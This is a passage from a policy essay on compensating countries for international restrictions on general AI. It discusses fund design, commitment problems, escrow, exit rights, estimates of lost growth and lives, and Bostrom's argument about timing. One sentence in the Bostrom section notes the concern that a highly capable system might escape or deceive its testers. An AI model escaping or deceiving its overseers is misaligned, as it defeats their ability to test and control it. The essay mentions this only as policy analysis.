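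A factory that stops using CFCs can send the fund an invoice for a new machine. Some losses from AI restrictions would be just as easy to invoice. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100 chips, a laboratory that had to give up 10,000 chips could claim up to $310 million. It could also claim for cancelled building contracts and staff retraining.

The loss from missing general AI can't be billed as a definite sum, because it depends on how much growth general AI would have added. Consider a country with an annual output of $100 billion that would otherwise not grow. If its finance ministry assumes that general AI would have added 0.2 percentage points to growth every year, the estimated loss of output in the tenth year of a halt is $2 billion. If the ministry assumes 2 points, the estimate is $22 billion. An auditor could check the arithmetic but not the growth assumption, and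 every claimant would have a reason to choose a higher one.

Trade Adjustment Assistance insisted on proof in its early years, and hardly anyone qualified, even though a displaced steelworker could point to a closed mill. A teacher who would have had a better AI tutor for her pupils in 2032 without the restrictions would have no way to prove her loss.

A fund that paid only invoiced costs would favour the wrong countries. The ozone fund has spent 61% of its money in Asia and the Pacific, where the factories were, and 10% in Africa. An AI fund that copied its rules would send most of its money to countries with laboratories and data centres, while Malawi would have almost nothing to claim for.

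Yasuní shows that clear figures are not enough by themselves. Ecuador asked for oil income it would forgo, whereas a factory owner in the ozone programme asks for the cost of a machine that an inspector can see. Most claims for the lost benefits of general AI would resemble Ecuador's, except that nobody knows how large those benefits would be.

### When the money comes and who votes on it

The ozone fund pays in instalments, and a country must report on how it used one before it gets the next, so each side risks only a little at a time. In the North Korean reactor deal, by contrast, the donors were to deliver the crucial nuclear parts only after much of the construction was done and inspectors were satisfied about North Korea's past activities. The project never reached that point. South Korea lost over a billion dollars, and North Korea never received any electricity from the reactors.

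Paying in instalments would suit the closing of AI laboratories, because inspectors could confirm each quarter that chips were in declared facilities before the fund released the next payment. Instalments would suit missed growth less well. A fridge factory converts once, but a country without better general AI could fall further behind what it might have had for as long as the halt lasts. Donors would have to keep paying for decades, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* described even $30 million a year of fuel oil as dependent on Congress's willingness to fund it.

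An equal vote is the easiest feature to copy, because recipients can have one on the fund without having one on the training limit. It makes them more likely to accept the fund's decisions, and it could stop donors from attaching new conditions the way Congress did with the fuel oil. But a vote matters little if the fund has little money, as is true of the loss and damage fund, where developing countries hold 14 of the 26 board seats.

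### Finding a substitute

A fridge without CFCs keeps food just as cold, so families in China and India gave up nothing they would notice. Narrow AI is a similar substitute for some purposes, such as reading X-rays or forecasting floods. It would not replace a general system that a poor country hoped to use to make up for a shortage of doctors, engineers and civil servants. Today's general assistants could do part of that work where the rules allowed people to keep them.

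The nuclear bargain also depended on separating the useful part of a technology from the dangerous part. A country can run a nuclear power station without building a bomb, although some of the same equipment can be used for both. Scher points out that this separation is harder with AI, where more powerful systems are also more dangerous.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an arrangement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, in which only countries that accepted international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The scheme lets frontier training continue under supervision, so the chips would give a country the access to frontier AI it wants. During a halt, the chips would still be useful for running existing models and training small new ones, but they would be a weaker reason to sign.

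Substitutes can also cause new problems. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. The fund now pays some factories to convert a second or third time. Almost all countries have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), so the bargain has survived the change. An AI fund would probably have to pay for repeat conversions too. If a country built its health service around a permitted biology model, and inspectors later found that the model could help design a virus, the country would have a fair claim for the cost of replacing the model.

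### The size of the bill

The ozone fund has received about $150 million a year on average, which rich countries can pay without most of their voters noticing. The industry it dealt with was also small. Scher puts the market for CFCs at about $10 billion around the time of the protocol, and compares this with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in August 2025. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company's shares. Nvidia's sales were about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13 times the CFC market. But that figure covers only one company and leaves out the value of what its customers hope to do with the chips.

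Larger promises have fared worse. The $100 billion a year in climate finance came late and mostly as loans, and Ecuador received almost none of the $3.6 billion it sought for leaving the oil under Yasuní in the ground. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the ozone fund has raised more than Ecuador asked for, although it took 34 years and the money was for equipment rather than for leaving a resource unused.

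Even the ozone fund, the most successful of its kind, now has trouble raising money. Its expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, more than a quarter below the previous three-year budget of $965 million, just as the fund's work on HFCs is growing. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the new budget adequate. Many delegates said it did not reflect what countries would need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

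## Would the promise be believed?

Suppose a country would accept $16 billion to close its AI laboratories, and a group of rich states offers it $3 billion a year for ten years. Both sides should want this deal. But once the laboratories have closed and the researchers have found other jobs, the rich states have what they were paying for. They could stop paying and save $3 billion a year, and the country would need years to rebuild what it gave up.

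The country can foresee this before it signs. Suppose it trusts the first payment but sees a 10% chance each year after that that the money will stop for good. Ignoring interest, the offer is then worth about $19.5 billion on average, and the country should still sign. If the chance is 20%, the offer is worth only $13.4 billion and the country should refuse. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because whoever makes it will later gain by breaking it. A refusal also hurts the rich states, which miss a deal they might have honoured.

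A country without laboratories is in a weaker position, because it has little to withhold at the start and nothing to take back later.

### How a majority can vote against its own gain

The same problem can defeat a reform inside a single country. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, give an example in which most people would gain from a reform but most vote against it. The version below uses 100 voters and puts the gains in dollars.

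| Voters | Actual effect on each | What each expects before the vote |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 who know they will gain | +$200 | +$200 |
| 20 who will gain but don't know it | +$200 | −$67 |
| 40 who will lose but don't know it | −$200 | −$67 |

The reform makes the country $4,000 richer, and if all voters knew their own result it would pass by 60 votes to 40. But 60 voters cannot tell whether they will gain or lose. Each of them has a one in three chance of gaining $200 and a two in three chance of losing $200, so each expects to lose about $67. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, even though nobody is irrational or unusually afraid of risk.

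Compensation would solve this if voters believed it would be paid. If each winner paid $120 in tax, each loser could receive $180. Winners would keep $80, losers would be only $20 worse off, and the uncertain voters would now expect to gain $13, so everyone would vote yes. After the reform, though, the 60 winners know who they are, and they are a majority. Each can save $120 by voting to abolish the tax. Voters who see this coming ignore the promised $180, and the reform still fails. Fernandez and Rodrik raise this difficulty in their conclusion but do not model it.

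The argument was developed to explain trade reform. In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened their economies against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policy.

Restrictions on general AI would leave many people similarly unsure. A translator cannot know whether better AI would have raised her income or ended her career. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, people learn how a reform affects them once it starts, so voters can repeal a reform that most of them turn out to dislike. But people would learn much less from a halt, because they would not see the catastrophe it prevented or the cure it delayed. Voters would still see the cost of a compensation fund, so they could turn against the payments.

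*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a published comment on the article of the same name, points out that people move into the activities a reform favours and then vote to preserve it. During a halt, people who joined or invested in narrow-AI companies might likewise vote to keep the restrictions. They would have much less reason to defend the compensation payments, unless the recipients spent the money on those companies' products.

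### Nobody to enforce a bargain on a state

Private parties solve most commitment problems with a contract, because courts can enforce it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the most productive arrangement, whoever holds the rights at the start. In politics, this would mean rulers and citizens choose the best policy and divide the gains.

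In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) explains why promises of compensation in politics often aren't credible. The state enforces contracts, so nobody can enforce one against the state. Rulers who keep their power cannot credibly promise not to use it. If they give it up in return for future payments, citizens cannot credibly promise to keep paying, because the former rulers can no longer force them to.

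A state that closes its AI programme for money loses its leverage, like a ruler who gives up power, because the programme was the reason anyone offered to pay.

Acemoglu acknowledges that reputation can partly replace enforcement when the parties expect to deal with each other again. In his model, this works only if what a ruler could seize today is not too large compared with the value of future cooperation. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, supports the general argument with its finding that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if some had more than others. Governments have far more at stake than players in a laboratory, but the finding is a reason to look for ways for them to commit themselves.

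### Companies, governments and coalitions

A company's promise should be the easiest to enforce, because courts have authority over companies. But the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) warns that a company rich enough to owe a windfall might be powerful enough to overturn the commitment or ignore it. A halt makes that less likely by keeping companies smaller. A company can also change its terms lawfully, as OpenAI did when it dropped its profit cap.

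If a single government makes the promise, no higher court can seize its money, and a new legislature can cancel what the last one promised. Voters may not object. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Most earlier promises of this kind were kept late or only in part, and recent aid cuts have probably made new ones harder to believe.

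A coalition is safer in one respect, because if ten states each owe $1 billion a year and one stops paying, the recipient still gets $9 billion. But each member has a reason to let the others pay, so the agreement needs to specify every member's share and who covers a shortfall. And if the United States and China led the coalition, no outside power could make both of them pay. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputational damage to be the main deterrent against great powers breaking an AI agreement, unless the parties can physically shut down one another's AI development.

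### When the recipient cheats

The recipient may also break its promise. A government could take the money, close its best-known laboratory and let the researchers carry on at a military base. The hidden project might run for years undetected, whereas a recipient notices a missed payment on the day it is due.

The usual answer is to make continued payment depend on compliance. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying access to AI's benefits to following safety rules. That requires inspectors whom both sides trust, since a payer could otherwise invent a violation to save money.

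Sometimes the party paying compensation is also the one whose compliance must be checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The United States agrees to slow down and lets China check that it has. It might also give China older models or a share of its economic growth. China would then have to worry both that the United States was secretly continuing development and that the promised benefits would never arrive.

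### Money the payer cannot take back

Paying in advance removes any doubt about whether the payer will keep the promise, but it also removes the recipient's financial reason to comply. It is also expensive. At 5% interest, replacing $10 billion a year for thirty years would take about $154 billion at the start, and few legislatures would approve that much in one vote.

An endowed fund under independent trustees deals with both kinds of cheating. The donors hand over the capital, and the trustees invest it, pay out the income, and suspend payments to a country if inspectors find forbidden work there. Paying $10 billion a year indefinitely would take $250 billion if the investments earned 4% above inflation. Donors could start with $50 billion, which would provide $2 billion a year whatever later governments decided. The trustees would need to keep the assets outside the donor countries, whose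 governments could otherwise freeze them, and donors should not be able to dismiss the trustees at will. The fund should not hold AI shares, which would lose value in a halt.

With escrow, the payer leaves something valuable with a third party and loses it by breaking the agreement. Patell and Guest consider escrow for a different promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. They identify three difficulties, all of which would affect a promise to pay compensation:

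- When to return the deposit. If the payer gets it back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and stop paying the next day.
- How much to ask for. A small deposit deters nobody, and a large one may be politically impossible.
- Theft. A strong enough state might take the deposit back by force, although the holder could destroy it first.

Their most practical suggestion is to use AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. The deposit would never have to end, because the United States could still use the chips.

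A deposit worth three years of payments at $10 billion a year would take about 960,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices. The chips might hold their value unusually well, because the MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient AI chips. But if the payer defaulted and the host country seized the chips, the host would have enough computing power for a forbidden training run. Disabling them would be safer, but that would punish the payer and give the recipients nothing. A deposit of cash or gold would avoid this problem, but the payer could not use it while it was on deposit.

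### Treaties and small steps

A treaty makes a promise more formal and breaking it more diplomatically damaging, but it does not create anyone to enforce the promise, and most treaties let members leave. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and it has used the exit clause of the Paris climate agreement twice. If a treaty has no exit clause, international law normally forbids members to leave unless all the others consent. Finke warns that a state with no lawful way out is more likely to break the rules instead.

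Finke proposes an AI agreement that would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A promise to pay compensation for thirty years is hard to believe when the agreement behind it may end after five. The payments would need a separate treaty, or a fund that already held the money.

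Another remedy is to pay in instalments, as the ozone fund does. The table shows the effect for the country that would close its laboratories for $16 billion, assuming the instalments total $20 billion.

| Arrangement | Most the country can lose if the payer cheats | Most the payer can lose if the country cheats |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full payment, then closure | $0 | $20 billion |
| Closure, then full payment | $16 billion | $0 |
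| Ten steps, paying before each closure | $0 | $2 billion |
| Ten steps, closing before each payment | $1.6 billion | $0 |

An agreement to close laboratories in steps is weakest at the final step. If the country closes its last laboratory before the last payment, the payer has no further closure to wait for and may keep the money. The country can foresee this and keep that laboratory open. The ninth step then becomes the final one, and the same reasoning applies to it. An agreement with no fixed end avoids this problem, as does a payer that cares about its reputation. Closing in steps also assumes that each tenth of the laboratories is equally dangerous, but a small team might be able to make a breakthrough with only the last tenth.

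Making the early steps reversible helps. A country could first switch off its largest computers without dismantling them, so that it could restart if the money stopped. Payers can also build a record of keeping their promises before asking for major concessions. In the second stage of the path towards a treaty that Scher and colleagues sketch, countries would be able to share in AI's advances through pooled resources before any of them accepts a binding limit on training.

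### A payer with overwhelming AI

All these devices depend on the payer still caring about money, trade or its reputation. A state with AI far ahead of everyone else's might not. It might have new weapons, immunity to nuclear attack and an economy that no longer needed foreign partners. It could then break any promise without consequences, and other states that expected this might refuse every deal it offered, including good ones.

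Patell and Guest explain why common forms of reassurance fail here. Reputation matters to a state that needs others to deal with it, but a state that AI had made powerful enough to dominate the others might not need them. Heavy spending now is weak evidence of good faith, because a state that planned to dominate the world would gladly spend the same amount to avoid a preemptive attack. A deposit that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. A government may also make the promise sincerely, but it or its successor may change its mind once it has the power. Patell and Guest do not assume that AI could give a state such an advantage, and they argue that less reassurance may be enough if rivals are unsure whether it could.

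Rivals could try to make a deal before anyone knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. The average share is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing. Bargaining early makes sense because a side that has already won has no reason to share. But the original problem remains, because the winner would still have to be unable to break the agreement.

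A narrow-only regime largely avoids this problem. If no state builds more capable general AI, none should get so far ahead that it can ignore all the others, and reputation, trade and deposits still give states reasons to keep their promises. A promise of modest compensation during a halt is therefore easier to believe than a promise to share enormous wealth after a race.

The protection depends on the halt, because a state that secretly built powerful general AI could break the limit and stop paying at the same time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements that rely only on verification become unstable if a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage before anyone responds. Checks that work almost in real time would leave a cheating state perhaps only a few hours before others responded, so recipients have their own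 reason to want good monitoring of the payers' chips. Some narrow military systems could also shift the balance of power. When the halt ends, the old problem returns, so recipients should give little weight to any payment due after that date.

### The right to leave

The most direct guarantee is to let a country resume its AI programme if the money stops. Suppose the members value the first country's halt at $60 billion and, after one payment, still owe it $27 billion. If the country could reopen its laboratories within months, defaulting would save the members $27 billion but lose them $60 billion, so they would keep paying even without a court or trustee.

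Unfortunately, the country enforces its claim to compensation by restarting the AI development that the treaty exists to prevent. Laboratories that can reopen within months also give a government that wants to cheat a head start. Scher and colleagues fear that if one country left and raced to superintelligence, others might follow. A budget dispute in Washington that delayed a payment could then restart a race that might kill everyone.

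The threat to leave also works best for the wrong countries. A government that believes superintelligence would destroy it too has little reason to leave, and the payers know this, so its threat is much less convincing than one from a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated. The right to leave would therefore give the most bargaining power to the states that fear AI least, and almost none to a country like Malawi, which has no AI laboratory to reopen.

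The MIRI draft almost removes this guarantee. A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must hand over or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it later tries to build superintelligence, other states may respond with sabotage or even military strikes. These rules are sensible for safety, but a country that left because it had not been paid would lose its AI programme and still have no compensation.

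Finke would require only four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The shorter notice period would suit an unpaid country better but give inspectors much less time. Finke includes an exit mainly in case a state outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would leave it out if no such state could realistically build frontier AI.

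Disabling some of a payer's chips would be a safer penalty for missed payments than lifting the training limit. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would stop new chips from working unless several parties regularly approved them. They intend the locks to restrain a country that leaves the treaty, but the same device could secure the payments. If a payer fell a year behind, the fund's trustees could withhold approval for some of its commercial chips until it paid. The payer would lose revenue without anyone training a more dangerous model, and Malawi would have the same protection as a country with AI laboratories. But the great powers would have to let outsiders switch off part of their AI industry, and they might agree to that only for a small share of their chips.

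## Are the sums large enough?

Even if everyone believes a promise of compensation, the sum may be too small. The sum needed depends on whether it has to match the growth that countries forgo, match the lives that earlier cures would have saved, or only persuade governments to agree to the restrictions. The lost growth could run to trillions of dollars and the lost lives to millions, while most governments might agree for a fairly small sum.

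### How much growth AI would add

Economists often estimate AI's effect on productivity from how much of an economy's work it can do and how much it saves on that work. Daron Acemoglu's estimate is the best-known low one. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) give Acemoglu's figures in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund paper. Tasks that AI could take over or speed up account for about 20% of wages, firms would find AI profitable for 23% of those tasks, and it would cut labour costs there by 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of all costs. Multiplying the four numbers gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method but assumed that AI affects 60% of tasks, is profitable for half of them and saves 40% of labour costs there, which gave them a gain of 6.8%, almost ten times as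 much.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates Acemoglu's calculation with experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers who used language models. It projects that the models will make people 175% more productive at the affected tasks, on average over the decade, and concludes that the whole economy would gain about 20%. But this assumes that every affected task is worth automating, while Acemoglu counted only 23% of them. Using his figure reduces the gain to 4.6%.

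The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) puts the midpoint of published estimates at 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year and the optimistic ones at about 1 point. Its most ambitious scenario adds 1.9 points by assuming that the whole world matches the best decade of productivity growth any economy has had. For comparison, electricity may have added 0.9 points a year in Europe, and computers and the internet about 0.5.

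Most economists expect something in this range even if AI improves very quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), 69 economists predicted American growth of 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a company as well as a good chief executive. In that scenario their median forecast was still only 3.5%, with a range of uncertainty for 2050 from 1% to 7%. The 14% now looks low. The survey closed in February 2026, and today's agents can already do some of what its middle scenario described for 2030, such as coding jobs that would take a person several days.

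Forecasts of explosive growth start from the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Each improvement would then supply more and better AI researchers, although new ideas also get harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a ratio that exceeds 1 when the growth in the research workforce more than offsets this difficulty. Estimates from past data range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

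Faster progress in AI does not necessarily bring equally fast economic growth. If AI did half of a job instantly and a person did the other half at the old speed, output would double and then stop rising. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the remaining human tasks "weak links" and argues that growth will not accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the American economy around this idea. In an early draft, AI raised output by 4% by 2040, and an explosion was perhaps visible after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks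 automation will come sooner than Jones does.

### Smaller gains in poor countries

Nearly all these figures describe rich economies. Cerutti and colleagues are among the few who estimate the effect on poor ones. They scale each country's gain by the share of its jobs that AI affects and by how ready the country is to use AI, which depends on its internet access, skills and laws. They estimate that after ten years AI raises output in low-income countries by 0.9% to 2.7%, compared with 1.8% to 5.4% in the United States. Language models can do less of the farm and manual work that occupies most people in the poorest countries. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, gives a similar reason, that poor countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most.

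Cerutti and colleagues also model export restrictions on chips and other AI technology, which they assume would halve the productivity gains of poor countries and of every emerging economy except China. The MIRI draft would impose similar restrictions on countries outside the treaty. Members could prevent much of this loss by continuing to sell those countries access to permitted AI, which would cost far less than compensating them later.

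The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) is much more hopeful. It says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Taken as a growth forecast, this would mean that a country that normally grows 4% a year would grow 48% a year for ten years. The claim is therefore better read as a hope about schools, clinics and farms, and it applies only if governments quickly fix their power supplies, internet connections and institutions.

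### The loss in dollars

Turning extra growth into a sum of money takes one formula:

**loss in year T = Y × [(1 + g + d)ᵀ − (1 + g)ᵀ]**

Here *Y* is what a group of countries produces today, *g* is its growth rate without the extra AI, and *d* is the growth that AI would have added each year. Suppose a group of developing countries produces $10 trillion and grows 4% a year. If general AI would have added half a percentage point a year, the group would have produced $15.53 trillion in year ten instead of $14.80 trillion, a loss of $0.73 trillion that year. The losses over the decade total about $3.5 trillion.

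That calculation overstates the loss by assuming that the restrictions would eliminate all AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that the low estimates consider only what recent models can do. So if Acemoglu is right, nearly all of AI's modest benefit comes from systems that Aguirre's scheme and the MIRI draft would leave in use, and the restrictions would cost almost nothing. A rule that literally allowed only narrow AI would sacrifice much more of that benefit.

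The last column of the table assumes that existing and narrow AI would still add up to 0.3 points a year, about as much as Cerutti and colleagues' high estimate for low-income countries.

| Growth added by all AI, in points a year | Comparable to | Loss in year ten if all of it disappears | Loss if existing and narrow AI still add up to 0.3 points |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.07 | Acemoglu's estimate | $0.10 trillion | none |
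| 0.3 | Cerutti and colleagues' high case for low-income countries | $0.43 trillion | none |
| 0.5 | Computers and the internet | $0.73 trillion | $0.29 trillion |
| 1 | The World Bank's optimistic case | $1.49 trillion | $1.03 trillion |
| 1.9 | The World Bank's most ambitious scenario | $2.94 trillion | $2.44 trillion |
| 9 | Growth of 13% throughout the decade | $19 trillion | $18 trillion |
| 26 | Growth of 30% throughout the decade | $123 trillion | $120 trillion |

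The loss in the bottom row is as large as the world's total output today. The estimates are so far apart that the choice of *d* matters more than anything else in the calculation.

The 0.3 points are a guess and could be too high. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that developing countries can benefit from AI without building "trillion-dollar, all-purpose models", for example through phone apps that identify crop diseases. But many such apps are adapted from somebody else's general model, and some would stop improving if that model did.

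The losses would be largest where the AI being restricted is most dangerous. Growth of 30% a year would require AI that can do almost all human work, including AI research, and advocates of restrictions fear this kind of AI most. A government that claimed $120 trillion would be assuming that such systems arrived and nothing went badly wrong.

### The cost of delay in lives

The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites add up to 62 million a year. Many are from diseases that medicine can already prevent or cure, such as tuberculosis and malaria, which together kill about 1.8 million people a year. These patients mainly need money and clinics, and waiting for better general AI does little for them. Others have diseases that no treatment reliably stops, such as motor neurone disease, most dementias and many advanced cancers. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year, though some would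 live if they could get existing treatment.

The number of lives lost to a delay is the number of deaths a cure would prevent each year, multiplied by how many years sooner general AI would have delivered it.

| Deaths a year that the cures would prevent | 2 years sooner | 5 years sooner | 10 years sooner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million (a few major diseases) | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million |
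| 5 million (half of cancer deaths) | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| 40 million (most deaths from ageing and disease) | 80 million | 200 million | 400 million |

"Sooner" here means sooner than narrow and existing AI would have managed. General models already do original scientific research, and scientists could keep using today's versions during a halt under either design. Suppose that these versions and specialist tools would find a cure in 2045, and that better general AI would have found it in 2040. The halt then delays the cure by five years, however long the halt lasts. The delay would be small if today's models could find most of the cures that better ones would, but it could approach the full length of the halt if they could find hardly any.

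New drugs need years of trials, so if a ten-year halt began now, most of the people who died as a result would be those who fall ill in the late 2030s and 2040s. Many of them are healthy today and do not know they have anything to lose.

Money can also save lives, which makes the comparison less hopeless than it looks. The pneumococcal vaccine programme saved roughly one life for every $7,000 it spent. At that rate, $10 billion a year would save 1.4 million people annually, and matching the 25 million deaths in the table's middle case would take about 17 years. Most of those saved would be small children with sixty years ahead of them, so the years of life saved could exceed the years lost. But the vaccine was unusually cost-effective, and saving later lives would cost more.

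### Bostrom's argument about timing

Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence is the most detailed attempt to weigh such deaths against the danger of AI. Besides the go-or-never comparison and its 97% threshold, Bostrom calculates how long people alive today should want to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some results for a model that values every year of life equally.

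| Risk of catastrophe if launched now | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 99% | Wait 36 years | Wait 16 years | Wait 4.9 years |

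Waiting is most worthwhile when safety research makes steady but slow progress. If the research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait and the launch is not much safer. The bottom row is close to MIRI's view, and a halt of decades is also best in Bostrom's model there when progress is slow. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and MIRI is therefore about the size of the risk.

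The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. Without discounting, a launch with a 50% risk and safety progress of 1% a year should happen at once. If people discount each later year by 3%, it should wait 29 years, because someone who cares mainly about the next few decades has little reason to risk them for a chance to live for centuries.

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it. Researchers could then test the real system, and he expects them to make the fastest progress in the first weeks and months. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A narrow-only regime would stop general AI development much earlier, so by his reasoning it would give up the most productive period of safety research. MIRI could answer that a system this capable might escape or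 deceive its testers, in which case building it is already the dangerous step.

One of Bostrom's results strengthens the case for investing in narrow medical AI. If people could be confident that ordinary research would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, most of them could wait for general AI. A fifty-year delay would then lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years does now. Money spent on narrow medical AI could therefore reduce the loss as well as help compensate for it.

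Bostrom also argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. He says that although poor countries have younger populations, the average person there has fewer years left than the average person in a rich country, because people in poor countries die earlier. If so, poor countries do not gain more than rich ones from the added safety when the gain is counted in years of life.

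The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the argument "abhorrent". He objects that it leaves out future generations and that most people do not want what the model assumes they want. He thinks someone asked to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life would find the question absurd. He also says that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom does not discuss.

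Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he would defend this way of counting only as one part of a sensible view, not as the correct one. That is a large concession, but people alive now would still lose, and theirs is the loss that matters for compensation. Haggstrom's demand for consent applies to a ban too, since dying patients have not agreed to one.

### The price of consent

A country without AI laboratories may sign an agreement in return for compensation far smaller than its losses, because it would forgo most of the growth from general AI whether or not it signs. The minimum it will accept depends on how much of the loss it could avoid by not signing.

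Suppose the countries that produce $10 trillion could recover a tenth of their forgone growth by refusing the restrictions, perhaps by buying general AI from a rival developer outside the treaty. With half a percentage point of extra growth at stake, they would need about $73 billion in compensation in year ten instead of $730 billion. If existing and narrow AI still supplied 0.3 percentage points of that growth, the figure would fall to $29 billion. The tenth is an assumption, since no published study seems to have estimated the price of such consent. The fraction would be higher if a capable rival stayed outside the treaty, and close to zero if nobody did.

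The calculation is different for the United States and China, the two countries that have to stop first. If the United States refuses, general AI goes on improving, so the country keeps most of the benefit. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect American output in 2050 to be $54.7 trillion if AI progress is rapid and $43.7 trillion on their overall forecast. No fund could pay the United States the difference of $11 trillion a year. It will agree to stop only if it fears the danger enough, and the same is probably true of China.

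### The money available

Foreign aid is the obvious source of money for poor countries, and it is shrinking fast. Donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their national income, according to the OECD (2026). After inflation, that was 23% less than the year before, the largest annual fall on record. The United States accounts for about 70% of the cut. The OECD expects aid to fall another 6.9% in 2026, to $152 billion at 2024 prices (*ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term*, 2026).

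Aid cuts have affected health most. The OECD expects health aid to fall by between 29% and 46% from 2024 to 2026, with cuts of up to 57% for tuberculosis and 60% for malaria. Malawi depends on foreign money for about 60% of its health spending and may lose half of its health aid from individual donor governments. Even if a compensation fund paid for a Malawian clinic's X-ray software, these cuts might leave the clinic unable to afford a nurse.

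The two largest global health funds are small compared with the losses in growth. In 2025 donors pledged a little over $11 billion to the Global Fund over three years and more than $9 billion to Gavi over five. Together, that is less than $6 billion a year.

The AI industry has much more money, but most of it is going into construction. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $400 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, while OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion. A 10% levy on that capital spending would have raised about $40 billion. But a halt would lead companies to cancel many of the projects, so the levy would raise much less just as the compensation payments fell due.

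Three amounts of new money are plausible. A fund of $10 billion a year would be nearly twice as large as the Global Fund and Gavi together. A fund of $70 billion a year would take 0.1% of rich countries' output and do little more than reverse the aid cuts of 2025 and 2026, which come to about $61 billion a year at 2024 prices. If every donor met the UN's target of 0.7% of national income, which few do, aid would rise by about $310 billion a year.

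### Which losses the money could cover

The table shows the largest growth effect that each sum could fully compensate for in year ten, after subtracting what existing and narrow AI would still add. The calculation assumes that both groups of countries grow 4% a year.

| New money a year | Countries producing $10 trillion | Countries producing $1 trillion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 billion | 0.007 points | 0.07 points |
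| $70 billion | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| $310 billion | 0.2 points | 2 points |

The sums could be large enough for the poorest countries. If these countries together produce about $1 trillion, $70 billion a year would cover half a point of lost growth, which is more than Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to add in low-income countries even in their high case. The same money would give $100 a year to each of the nearly 700 million people Dennis and colleagues count as living in extreme poverty.

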